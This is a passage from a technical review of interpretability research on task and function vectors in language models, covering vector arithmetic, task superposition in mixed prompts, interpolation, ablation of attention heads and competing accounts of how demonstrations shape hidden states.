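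*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a correction that applies only to tokens that need it. The method measures how far each token's hidden state already extends in the desired direction, a number ρ. If ρ is below a threshold m, it adds

2α(m − ρ)

in that direction. With α = 0.5 and m = 4, a token at 1 moves by 3, a token at 3.9 moves by 0.1, and a token at 6 doesn't move at all. The direction is the same for every token, but the size of the correction depends on the token's current state, so the method no longer adds one fixed vector.

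## What happens when vectors or demonstrations for different tasks are combined?

Adding vectors from different tasks can make a model perform a new task that combines parts of the original ones, although the results vary widely between tasks and models. Mixing demonstrations of different tasks in one prompt usually makes the model divide its probability among the answers to the separate tasks instead. The two experiments are easy to confuse because both involve a vector that combines several tasks. In the first, researchers extract a vector from each task's own prompts and add the vectors together, while in the second, the model combines the tasks as it processes the mixed prompt.

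### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Todd and colleagues tested addition with tasks on short lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", four of these tasks have the following answers:

| | Copy the item | Name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First item | Italy | Rome |
| Last item | France | Paris |

They extracted function vectors for three of the tasks from ordinary few-shot prompts and used them to compute a vector for the fourth:

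Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

This should work if each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that transforms it. The right side is then

(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

They computed vectors in the same way for seven other tasks that operate on the last item. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent with ten demonstrations, with a function vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the task, and with the computed vector. Unlike the main function vector results, these figures include queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

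| Task on the last item | Few-shot | Direct vector | Computed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Capitalization | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Capital of a country | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| English to French | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| First letter, capitalized | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Maker of a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |

The computed vector scores higher than the direct one on seven of the eight tasks and higher than few-shot prompting on three. On capitals, it scores nearly twice as high as prompting with ten demonstrations. On French, it scores 6 percent, against 45 percent for demonstrations, but the direct vector scores only 16 percent, so most of that loss doesn't come from addition.

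Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it are separate processes, which different parts of a vector can trigger. If the vectors split exactly into two such parts, the computed vector should equal the direct one and score the same. The scores on capitals, 60 percent for the computed vector and 15 percent for the direct one, therefore don't fit an exact split, even though they look like the account's greatest success. The direct vector may do poorly because GPT-J has trouble inferring the task from the demonstrations, while each of the three simpler tasks may be easier to infer. Todd and colleagues build vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

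Their results for Llama 2 are closer to what the account predicts, especially in the largest model:

| Task on the last item | 13B: few-shot | 13B: direct | 13B: computed | 70B: few-shot | 70B: direct | 70B: computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 53 | 26 | 17 | 67 | 43 | 47 |
| Capitalization | 94 | 63 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 95 |
| Capital of a country | 86 | 73 | 37 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| English to French | 75 | 32 | 12 | 84 | 13 | 17 |
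| Past tense | 96 | 22 | 24 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| Plural | 89 | 43 | 53 | 98 | 69 | 69 |
| First letter, capitalized | 85 | 89 | 89 | 67 | 60 | 68 |
| Maker of a product | 47 | 44 | 60 | 49 | 34 | 34 |

In Llama 2 70B, the computed vector always matches the direct one or beats it by at most 8 points, and the two do well or badly in the same cases. For French, the computed vector scores only 17 percent, but the direct vector scores only 13, so the problem is the function vector for French and not the arithmetic.

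On the capitals task, Llama 2 13B shows the opposite of GPT-J's result. Its computed vector scores 37 percent, about half as much as the direct vector and far below few-shot prompting. The computed vector's advantage over demonstrations in GPT-J is therefore weak evidence about models in general. That advantage is largely due to GPT-J's low few-shot accuracy of 32 percent.

A control would make these results easier to interpret. The last item of the list is closest to the end of the prompt, so a model might favor it whatever the vector. If so, the First-Capital vector alone could produce some capitals of the last country. The published tables don't include a test of that vector alone, or the accuracy without any vector.

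Similar arithmetic may work on a model's weights. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vectors of parameters adapted to simple functions can be combined by analogy to implement new functions.

### Adding vectors in models that take images

In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) tested a simpler sum, with no subtraction, in three models that accept both images and text. Their tasks concern objects' shape, color, material, size and position. In one two-attribute example, the prompt contains an image and the words "red cube", and the answer is "no".

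One experiment combined two task vectors for a query about color and shape. It extracted one vector from three demonstrations of the color task and the other from three demonstrations of the shape task, then added both to the last token's hidden state while the model processed the query without demonstrations.

For comparison, they extracted a vector directly from demonstrations of the two-attribute task. They also added vectors for randomly chosen attributes. The images came from CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and GQA, which contains photographs. Each task had 200 test queries, and they averaged over three runs. Averaging their results over the pairs of attributes gives the following accuracies in percent.

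| Model and images | Pairs | Few-shot | Direct vector | Sum | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B, CLEVR | 10 | 73.5 | 68.5 | 66.5 | 38.6 |
| IDEFICS-8B, GQA | 3 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 65.0 | 26.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEVR | 5 | 68.6 | 41.8 | 19.6 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA | 3 | 67.7 | 61.3 | 64.7 | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, CLEVR | 5 | 55.6 | 64.2 | 21.4 | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, GQA | 3 | 65.7 | 63.3 | 59.7 | – |

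In IDEFICS-8B, the sum does about as well as the direct vector and much better than a random sum. Shi and colleagues conclude that task vectors in these models combine by addition. Their results support this for all three models on photographs, but only for IDEFICS-8B on CLEVR. In the other two models, no sum scores above 27 percent on CLEVR. On size and position in LLaVA-1.5, the direct vector scores 95 percent and the sum scores 27 percent.

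Going from two demonstrations to three also cut accuracy by more than half on shape and color in Qwen2-VL. Accuracy fell from 75 to 34 percent with few-shot prompting, from 73 to 35 percent with the direct vector, and from 50 to 18 percent with the sum. One extra example shouldn't halve few-shot accuracy on such a simple task, so something other than the vectors may be affecting the scores.

Adding three vectors together can also work. On color, size and material together, the sum scored 96 percent, compared with 86 percent for the direct vector and 58 percent for a random sum. On shape, color and position, the sum scored 52 percent, compared with 77 percent for the direct vector. These results appear to be from IDEFICS-8B.

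Shi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the sum and the direct vector. On CLEVR, it was between 0.74 and 0.83 in IDEFICS-8B and between 0.85 and 0.90 in the other two models, so the vectors are most alike in the models where the sum fails. Whole hidden states share a lot of content whatever the task, and even random sums reached a similarity of 0.76 to 0.82 with the direct vector in those two models. A high cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that two vectors have the same effect.

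Shi and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time to find which mattered most when they injected each vector. Seven of the top ten heads were the same for the sum and the direct vector.

The answer format may account for some of the accuracy. Without a vector, the models scored 0 percent on shape and material, presumably because they didn't answer "yes" or "no". If the correct answers are always "yes" or "no" and equally common, a summed vector that only made the models answer in that form would raise accuracy to about 50 percent without conveying either attribute.

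### Mixing demonstrations in one prompt

When a prompt mixes demonstrations of several tasks, a model often gives substantial probability to the correct answer for more than one of them. Xiong, Cai and colleagues call this task superposition in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024). Their prompts contained 20 demonstrations of each task in random order, followed by one query. In one test, the demonstrations were sums with the answer in digits, English, French or Spanish, such as "11 + 26 → 37" and "30 + 25 → fifty-five".

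Llama-3 70B assigned "174" a probability of 52 percent when given "91 + 83 →" after such a mixture. The three written-out answers received between 11 and 22 percent each, and everything else about 2 percent in total. All four probabilities come from a single prompt. For longer answers, Xiong, Cai and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of their tokens.

They describe this behavior with an approximate formula:

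P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ_t P(output | task t, prompt) × P(task t | prompt)

Each task contributes its own answer, weighted by how strongly the prompt indicates that task. If the weights matched the demonstrations exactly, each of the four answers would have a 25 percent probability.

In practice, models weight the tasks unevenly. In the addition test, Qwen-1.5 72B favored answers in English, while GPT-3.5 did not strongly favor any of the tasks. In another test, the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or write the country's name in uppercase, and GPT-3.5 strongly favored naming the capital. When the four tasks were to give a word's first or last letter in lowercase or uppercase, all three models gave the uppercase last letter close to zero probability, and much of the total probability went to irrelevant outputs.

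Larger models matched the mixture of tasks better. Xiong, Cai and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six tasks involving a two-digit number, such as doubling it, squaring it and adding one. In the larger models, more of the six correct answers were among the six most likely outputs, and the answers' probabilities were closer to each task's share of the demonstrations.

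A model can behave this way without seeing mixed prompts in training. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters to copy one character from a string of eight, using only prompts that each demonstrated a single position. When half of the demonstrations in a new prompt copied the second character and half copied the sixth, the model gave each of the two answers a probability of about 50 percent. They also proved that a seven-layer model with enough attention heads can perform several tasks in superposition, although the proof doesn't show that training would produce such a model.

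The model assigns probability to several answers at once, but each answer it writes normally follows only one task. This superposition mostly ends once the model has written its first token. If the answer starts with "one", the rest will be in English, because the model continues what it has already written. Xiong, Cai and colleagues call this "generation collapse".

### Where a mixed prompt's vector lies

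Xiong, Cai and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B with single-task and mixed prompts to see how superposition looks inside a model. They plotted the vectors on two axes chosen to separate the tasks. Vectors from an equal mixture of three tasks lay near the center of the triangle formed by the single-task vectors. Vectors from a mixture of two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for those tasks, at a point that depended on the proportion of each task in the mixture.

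The plot shows only two dimensions out of 4,096, chosen because they distinguish the tasks. Mixed vectors could also differ from single-task vectors in directions that the plot does not show.

The way function vectors form offers a possible explanation. Wang and colleagues found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its individual demonstrations. Suppose a mixed prompt has n₁ demonstrations of one task and n₂ of another, all with equal weight, and that each demonstration contributes roughly the vector of its own task. The prompt's vector would then be

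v ≈ (n₁ v₁ + n₂ v₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

This is a point on the line between v₁ and v₂, and it moves towards the vector for whichever task has more demonstrations. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest this link to superposition. They note that the heads seem to add the demonstrations' contributions instead of selecting only one, but that the tasks could still compete in later layers. Each of their prompts demonstrated only one task, so they haven't tested the formula on mixtures.

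Unequal weights could explain some of the models' preferences. The heads tend to give more weight to later demonstrations and to those that make the task clear. A task with clearer demonstrations could therefore receive a disproportionate share of the probability. Random ordering keeps any task from consistently benefiting from later positions, but differences in clarity remain.

### Interpolating between two task vectors

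The plot only shows a correlation, so Xiong, Cai and colleagues also built blended vectors and injected them. They took the task vectors for two tasks and computed

v_λ = λ v₁ + (1 − λ) v₂

The combined vector v_λ equals the first task's vector when λ is 1 and the second's when λ is 0. One pair of tasks was copying the first or the second number from a query such as "14@27=", and another was translating a number into German or Italian. For each λ, the researchers overwrote the separator's hidden state with v_λ in 100 new queries without demonstrations.

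The blended vectors produced superposition. As λ increased, probability moved from the second task's answer to the first task's. For the translation tasks, the two correct answers were usually the two most likely outputs.

Blended vectors only partly reproduce the effect of real mixed prompts. With blended vectors, the model gave more probability to irrelevant outputs, which received a large share of the total in the translation test. The probabilities also changed less evenly with λ than with the proportion of each task's demonstrations in a real prompt. Xiong, Cai and colleagues conclude that combining task vectors is enough to produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

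The way a model turns vectors into probabilities would lead us to expect both differences. Suppose we blended the vectors at the final layer, where each word's score is a linear function of the hidden state if we ignore rescaling. Blending the vectors would then blend the scores, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant. The result would be

P(y) ∝ P₁(y)^λ × P₂(y)^(1−λ)

whereas dividing probability in proportion to the demonstrations would give

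P(y) = λ P₁(y) + (1 − λ) P₂(y)

In an invented example with two tasks, injecting either task's vector makes the model assign 98 percent probability to that task's answer, 1 percent to the other task's answer and 1 percent to an irrelevant word.

| λ | What we blend | First answer | Second answer | Irrelevant word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | probabilities | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | vectors | 47.6 | 47.6 | 4.8 |
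| 0.75 | probabilities | 73.8 | 25.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | vectors | 88.3 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

Blending the vectors makes the irrelevant word almost five times as likely at the midpoint. It also steepens the switch between tasks, so a λ of 0.75 favors the first answer by about ten to one instead of three to one. The experiment used middle layers, and later layers can transform the blend in other ways, so this is only part of a possible explanation.

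Later layers can in fact learn to turn a blended vector into a proper mixture of probabilities. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on data from three known tasks, such as predicting rolls of three differently loaded dice. In the middle layers, the hidden state was close to

h ≈ average state + Σ_k β_k θ_k + current token's vector

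where θ_k is the vector for task k and the weights β_k are never negative and add up to 1. The weights closely followed the probability of each task given the data so far, according to Bayes' rule.

Yan and colleagues then replaced the weights with random ones and compared the model's predictions with the matching mixture of the tasks' predictions. Replacing the weights reduced the divergence from that mixture from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Assigning the weights to the wrong task vectors worked much less well, so the individual vectors matter, not only the plane that contains them.

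Evidence from large pretrained models is weaker, because Yan and colleagues only observed the models' hidden states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three invented characters. The weight on the correct character rose from one third to 0.95 as the number of statements grew.

Bayes' rule doesn't directly explain mixed prompts, however. In the training data of Yan and colleagues, every sequence comes from a single task, so a vector between tasks represents uncertainty about which task produced the sequence. Suppose each demonstration multiplies the odds of its own task by ten. After 12 demonstrations of one task and 8 of the other, the odds would favor the first by 10,000 to 1 if the whole prompt came from a single task. The small GPT-2 model was trained only on single tasks, yet its probabilities roughly follow the proportions in the prompt, which would be 60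 to 40 in this example. Adding up the demonstrations' contributions fits this behavior better.

### Why a blend is not a sequence or a rule

Combining two tasks can mean several things. For example, the query might be "France", and the two tasks might be naming a country's capital and writing its name in capital letters.

- A blend gives some probability to "Paris" and some to "FRANCE".
- A sequence applies one task to the result of the other and gives "PARIS".
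- A rule that depends on the input picks one task for each query, such as the capital for European countries and capital letters for all others.

Blending the outputs can't produce the sequence. Neither task alone gives "PARIS" more than negligible probability, so no weighted average of their probabilities does either. Likewise, the three tasks used to compute the Last-Capital vector have the answers "France", "Rome" and "Italy", and no mixture of these contains "Paris".

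The computed vector can work because it lies outside the triangle formed by the three original vectors. Interpolation uses only positive weights, which keep the result inside that triangle, but the weights in the Last-Capital formula are 1, 1 and −1, and the negative one moves the result out. The model's later layers then have to find both the last country and its capital, and none of the three original tasks requires both steps.

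Xiong, Cai and colleagues mention that models can also combine tasks, such as by giving a sum in French. But in their addition test, the prompt includes demonstrations of sums given in French, so the model doesn't have to work out how to combine addition and translation.

Demonstrating steps separately can even make it harder for a model to perform them in sequence. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a star before two words means replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means swapping their order. Given "* Rich Humble #", the model should answer "Proud Poor". The prompts contained demonstrations of each step alone and of both steps together, with the demonstrations in random order.

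Across 12 models and nine such combinations, accuracy usually rose with more demonstrations of the full combination and fell with more demonstrations of the single steps. In LLaMA 13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points as the number of demonstrations per step rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one step, and adding demonstrations of a step made them more likely to perform that step alone. This resembles superposition, where each task's share of the probability grows with its share of the demonstrations.

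The models seem to have matched queries to demonstrations mainly by their symbols. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used different symbols for the full combination, adding single-step examples had little effect. They also rewrote the single-step examples as incomplete examples of the full combination, with a special mark for each missing step. This raised accuracy, apparently because it showed the models where each step belonged.

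An output with several sub-tasks poses a different problem, because the model may not form the vector for a later part until just before it writes that part. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* also reports this.

A rule that depends on the input needs different task weights for different queries. If the rule is to name the capital only for European countries, the weight on that task should be 1 for "France" and 0 for "Japan". An interpolated vector has the same λ for every query, so at λ = 0.5 it would weight both tasks equally for both countries. Later layers could in principle use the query to choose between the tasks, but on the two-way mappings in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, LLaMA 7B with a task vector did about as well as picking the direction at random.

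## Do models really pass the task through one vector?

Getting the right answers by injecting a vector shows that the vector is enough to make the model perform the task. Showing that the model also passes the task through one vector in an ordinary few-shot run requires separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| One vector is enough to trigger the task. | The model performs the task with the vector and no demonstrations. |
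| The vector doesn't depend on the query. | With the same demonstrations, the arrow's hidden state is the same for every query, or the differences have no effect. |
| The model normally relies on the vector, not on direct access to the demonstrations. | In a few-shot run, accuracy falls when researchers remove the vector's content, and holds up when they stop later layers from attending to the demonstrations. |
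| The task information is in one place. | Removing it there stops the model from performing the task, and no other token or layer makes up for the loss. |

High recovery supports the claim that one vector is enough, but not the claim that models pass the task through one vector when they have demonstrations. Injection tests use a bare query, so the later layers have no demonstrations to attend to.

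We learn more about how a model normally does a task when the vector recovers little of its few-shot performance. LLaMA 7B, for example, switches the case of letters far more reliably with demonstrations than with the vector, so in the few-shot run it must use something the copied vector lacks. That could be information about the query, direct access to the demonstrations, or hidden states at other tokens.

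### Does the vector depend on the query?

The dummy query shows that a vector can work without containing anything about the real query, but the arrow's state in an ordinary run may still contain information about that query.

Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and a different dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks, and each task formed its own cluster in a two-dimensional plot. The task therefore affects the vector more than the particular words do. But small differences between queries could still affect the answer. In a normal run, the arrow's state may also contain a partly computed answer as well as the task.

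In small models trained from scratch, Yang and colleagues found that task vectors were often weak and mixed with information about the query. This may be one reason they had to combine many prompts to get a useful vector for linear regression.

### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

Hendel and colleagues tested how much the model relies on the vector by giving it demonstrations of one task and overwriting the last arrow's hidden state with the vector for another. For example, the prompt might demonstrate naming the next letter while the vector comes from prompts that demonstrate capitalization. Given "m", the model should answer "n" if it follows the demonstrations and "M" if it follows the vector.

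| Demonstrations (task A) | Injected vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no injection | Accuracy on B, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capitalize the letter | 92 | 77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95 | 78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96 | 95 |

The model mostly performed the task in the vector, even though the layers after the injection could still attend to the demonstrations. If those layers normally took the task directly from the demonstrations, we would expect the model to keep performing task A, the demonstrated task. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector.

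The result for lists is weaker than it looks, because the three LLaMA models already output the first item of a list 77 to 96 percent of the time with neither demonstrations nor a vector. The injection may therefore have worked partly by erasing "last item" from the arrow's state, so that the model output the first item by default. The other two pairs don't have this problem, because the LLaMA models never capitalize a letter or produce an "-ing" form when given a bare query.

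The demonstrations probably still had some influence. In the LLaMA models, the vector for the first item scores 98 to 100 percent on bare queries, compared with 78 percent in the conflict test. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may have lowered accuracy on task B.

Overwriting the state also changes how the model can use the demonstrations. An attention head at the arrow uses the arrow's current hidden state to select which tokens to attend to. With the capitalization vector in place, later heads may no longer retrieve the information needed to name the next letter. The test therefore shows that the vector usually determines the output when it conflicts with the demonstrations. When the two agree, later layers could still use helpful details from the demonstrations.

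A more direct test would leave the arrow's state unchanged and block attention to the demonstrations in all layers after L. If accuracy did not drop, the model would not need to attend to the demonstrations again. The opposite test would replace the arrow's state at layer L with one that contains no task information, but leave the demonstrations accessible. If the model still performed the task, the information at the arrow would not be necessary. Both tests should include tasks on which injection fails, because the three pairs in the conflict test are the kind of simple tasks on which it usually works.

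### What happens without the heads that carry the task?

Removing parts of a model during a few-shot run can show which parts the task depends on. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function vector heads with induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "France" followed "Paris" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "France" more likely after a later "Paris".

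They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing between 1 and 20 percent of the attention heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over many tasks, which deletes information specific to the current task. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt. None of these tasks had been used to select the function vector heads.

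The top 2 percent of function vector heads and the top 2 percent of induction heads did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But function vector heads also tended to score highly as induction heads, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test with a control: they left the top function vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

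With this control, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing the two kinds grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2025) reports a different result for Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small share of induction heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32 percent and brought few-shot performance on language tasks close to the zero-shot level. Part of the disagreement may come from heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads, since Yin and Steinhardt also found, before controlling for this overlap,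 that removing induction heads hurt accuracy. Abstract patterns may also depend more on copying than Yin and Steinhardt's tasks did.

A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a group of heads is unimportant, because some heads can offset the effects of others. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on tasks that require inferring a rule, such as "A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, otherwise B". Some of the heads that responded to the demonstrated labels supported the right answer, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while removing the supporting heads lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

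In one case, the two effects nearly canceled. The log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one fell by 0.25 without the supporting heads, rose by 0.29 without the suppressing heads and barely changed without either. The model was right only 54.6 percent of the time, so it had hardly learned the rule, but the example shows that large contributions can offset each other and leave a net effect near zero.

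Even a large drop doesn't show whether the model relies on a vector or on direct access to the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues found that function vector heads at the last token get their information by attending to the demonstrations. Removing these heads therefore removes both the vector and much of the access. The heads also sit in several layers and add their outputs to the hidden state at different points, whereas an injection adds the combined output all at once.

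The order in which heads develop during training suggests that models can benefit from demonstrations without function vectors. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to improve about when the induction heads appeared. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, so the induction mechanism may help models learn the function vector mechanism.

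### Do models need to form a task vector?

Small models can learn from demonstrations without forming a usable task vector. Yang and colleagues trained models from scratch on tasks such as linear regression, then extracted vectors and injected them. In a three-layer model, predictions with the vector had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. In models with four or more layers, the task information tended to spread across layers, and no single layer stood out. In eight-layer models, predictions with the vector were nearly random, although the models performed the tasks well with demonstrations.

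The format of the prompt also mattered. Yang and colleagues found no sign of a task vector when they put an extra token between each input and output, like the arrow in a language model's prompt. A vector emerged only when they removed that token and put a placeholder at the start of the prompt. They suggest that language models use the arrow to summarize the task because they have learned its meaning from their training text, whereas in a small model it is a meaningless token.

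They could make a vector form by rewarding it in training. For each prompt, they minimized

error with demonstrations + error with only the query and the vector

where the vector came from a layer that they had chosen in advance. Eight-layer models trained this way performed almost as well with the vector as with demonstrations, provided the chosen layer was not among the first few. Their ordinary few-shot performance was about the same as before. The same architecture can therefore do equally well with or without a one-vector bottleneck, and good few-shot performance alone can't tell us which kind of model we have.

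The bottleneck did help in some unfamiliar situations. For example, models trained to form a vector adapted better when the task changed partway through a prompt. But small models trained on one family of tasks may develop differently from large language models, which learn many tasks from text.

### Identifying a task and carrying it out

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that early layers identify the task and later layers apply it. The researchers trained a 12-layer model on regression problems with 16 input numbers, only four of which affected the output. The model had to infer from the demonstrations which of four possible sets of numbers was relevant.

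At first, the hidden states for all four sets overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a method that considers all 16 numbers. Then the states for one set separated from the rest, and the model's errors on that set dropped to the level of a method that considers only four. The other sets separated later, with the same improvement. Replacing a state at layer 5 with the average state for another set raised the error if the model could already tell the two sets apart, and had little effect if it couldn't. The model therefore learned to identify each set and to use that knowledge at about the same time.

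In another experiment, a model learned three kinds of regression, but its hidden states for the three were not clearly separated. The model used many of the same attention heads for all three, and Han and colleagues suggest that one algorithm can solve them all. A model may not need a distinct vector for each task if it can treat them all the same way.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on two groups of tasks. In one, the model had to find the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other, it had to apply a logical operation to two binary numbers. They measured "task decodability", the share of middle-layer hidden states from which a nearest-neighbor method correctly identified the task. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher few-shot accuracy. Inserting an average state for the right task raised accuracy by up to 14 percent on the most distinct tasks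 but only about 2 percent on those whose states overlapped.

To test the division between early and late layers, they fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten of the model's 32 layers on these tasks. They also tried a prompt designed to make the task clearer.

| Version | Word types: decodability | Word types: accuracy | Binary numbers: decodability | Binary numbers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
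| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5 | 0.43 | 26.2 |
| First ten layers trained | 0.95 | 69.4 | 0.85 | 90.2 |
| Last ten layers trained | 0.68 | 33.9 | 0.43 | 66.3 |
| Clearer prompt | 0.97 | 34.4 | 0.90 | 57.2 |

Training the early layers helped more, as the theory predicts, but identifying the task can't be the whole explanation. The clearer prompt gave higher decodability but much lower accuracy than training the early layers did. The early layers must have learned something else that helps, such as how to represent the words or numbers.

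The result for the last ten layers on binary numbers is harder to fit with a strict division. Training these layers can't affect decodability, because Han and colleagues measured it at an earlier layer. Yet accuracy rose to 66.3 percent, while the nearest-neighbor method identified the task in only 43 percent of cases. The later layers may have taken the missing information directly from the demonstrations, or from parts of the hidden state that the nearest-neighbor method can't read.

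In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied in more detail how information reaches the arrow, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers can often tell what it represents from the text that activates it.

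Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model with 18 layers, has two kinds of feature related to tasks. Detection features respond when a text completes an instance of a task, and execution features respond just before the model has to perform it. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, an execution feature for antonyms is active on "and". In few-shot prompts, 97 percent of the detection features' total activation was on the demonstrated outputs, and 90 percent of the execution features' activation was on the arrows between inputs and outputs.

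Detection features worked best at layer 11 and execution features at layer 12. Removing the strongest detection feature for a task usually made the matching execution feature much weaker, but the link was weak for naming a person's profession and forming "-ing" words. The usual pattern is consistent with the model recognizing the task at each demonstrated output and passing that information to the arrow.

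The information at the arrow can have several parts. Translations into English from different languages shared one execution feature, and the model needed another feature to specify the language. The researchers could usually remove 50 to 80 percent of the features in a task vector's decomposition without weakening its effect.

These features account for only part of the computation. A network of 500 features, each at one type of token, preserved on average 60 percent of the model's performance in the layers studied. The analysis left out the first ten layers, so it couldn't trace the process from the start.

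### One summary, several local vectors, a subspace or a transformation?

Researchers have proposed at least four accounts of how demonstrations affect the model. The accounts are partly compatible, and each best explains different evidence.

The idea that the model passes the task through one summary vector best explains why copying a single state works so well on capitals and plurals, and why the model usually follows the injected task in the conflict test. It also fits the execution features, which are mostly active on arrows. It doesn't explain why extracted vectors fail when the model has to switch letter case, reverse a row of letters or fill in several named fields. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* attributes the failure on two-way tasks to a limit on what one combined demonstration can express, but a single vector can do more when it is learned than when it is extracted.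 The failures may therefore come from what the model normally stores at the arrow. The eight-layer models of Yang and colleagues are a clearer counterexample, because they learn from demonstrations without storing a usable summary in any one place.

The model may form a separate local vector for each demonstration. This would explain why LLaMA 7B gradually gets worse at judging string length as researchers erase more labels, and why the fields of a structured answer need different vectors. Detection features also appear at each demonstrated output, as this account predicts. On simple tasks, the local vectors could merge into one summary at the last token. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from individual demonstrations.

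The local vectors aren't fully independent, because the demonstrations exchange information before this sum forms. Wang and colleagues found that in ambiguous prompts, this exchange improved the function vector mainly by changing where the heads attend. It had a less consistent effect on the content they read from each demonstration. Local vectors also recover less than the full few-shot gain on categorization tasks.

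Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, propose that the task occupies only a low-dimensional subspace of the hidden state. They ran Llama-3-8B on 34 relations, such as country to capital, using 12 demonstrations with either correct or corrupted labels. They then copied parts of a hidden state from the correct run into the corrupted run for the same query.

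| What they copied | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (corrupted run) | 0 | 40.0 | 0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5 | 98% |
| Task subspace | 73 | 60.5 | 79% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0 | 0% |

The correct run scored 66.0 percent, so 73 dimensions recovered most of the difference. In a separate test, replacing part of the model's state made it follow a different relation in 58.8 percent of cases when the replaced part was the task subspace, compared with about 2 to 3 percent for a random subspace of the same size or one from an unrelated task.

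However, the subspace may contain answers as well as tasks. Tang and colleagues copied states at layer 30 of 32, where the model has probably computed most of the answer, and used the same query in both runs. Copying "Paris" would then look like copying the task of naming capitals. Also, a subspace found using only the identity of the 34 relations could have at most 34 dimensions. This one had 68 to 73, so it must also reflect differences between individual queries or answers.

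A test with a dummy query at a middle layer would avoid this leak. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that changing a subspace can also steer the model even if it doesn't normally use that subspace for the task. They describe how much of a hidden state matters, but don't establish whether the model gathers task information at one token or several. A single summary vector could lie within such a subspace.

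According to Xiong and colleagues, demonstrations scale each attention head's usual output and add a vector to it. Even when the scale and vector are fixed, the resulting change depends on the query. A model could therefore store the task in the same form for every query and still need a different correction for each one. This helps explain why their task operator does much better than a task vector on reversing letters, and why linear task vectors do better than fixed vectors on text classification.

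The equation for scaling and adding holds for any attention head, whatever mechanism the model uses, so it isn't evidence for this account by itself. The evidence comes from reusing the same scales and vectors on new queries. But a single function vector sometimes does almost as well as the task operator, so the operator's success doesn't show that the model needs all the changes the operator makes. The account also doesn't predict which tasks one fixed vector can handle.
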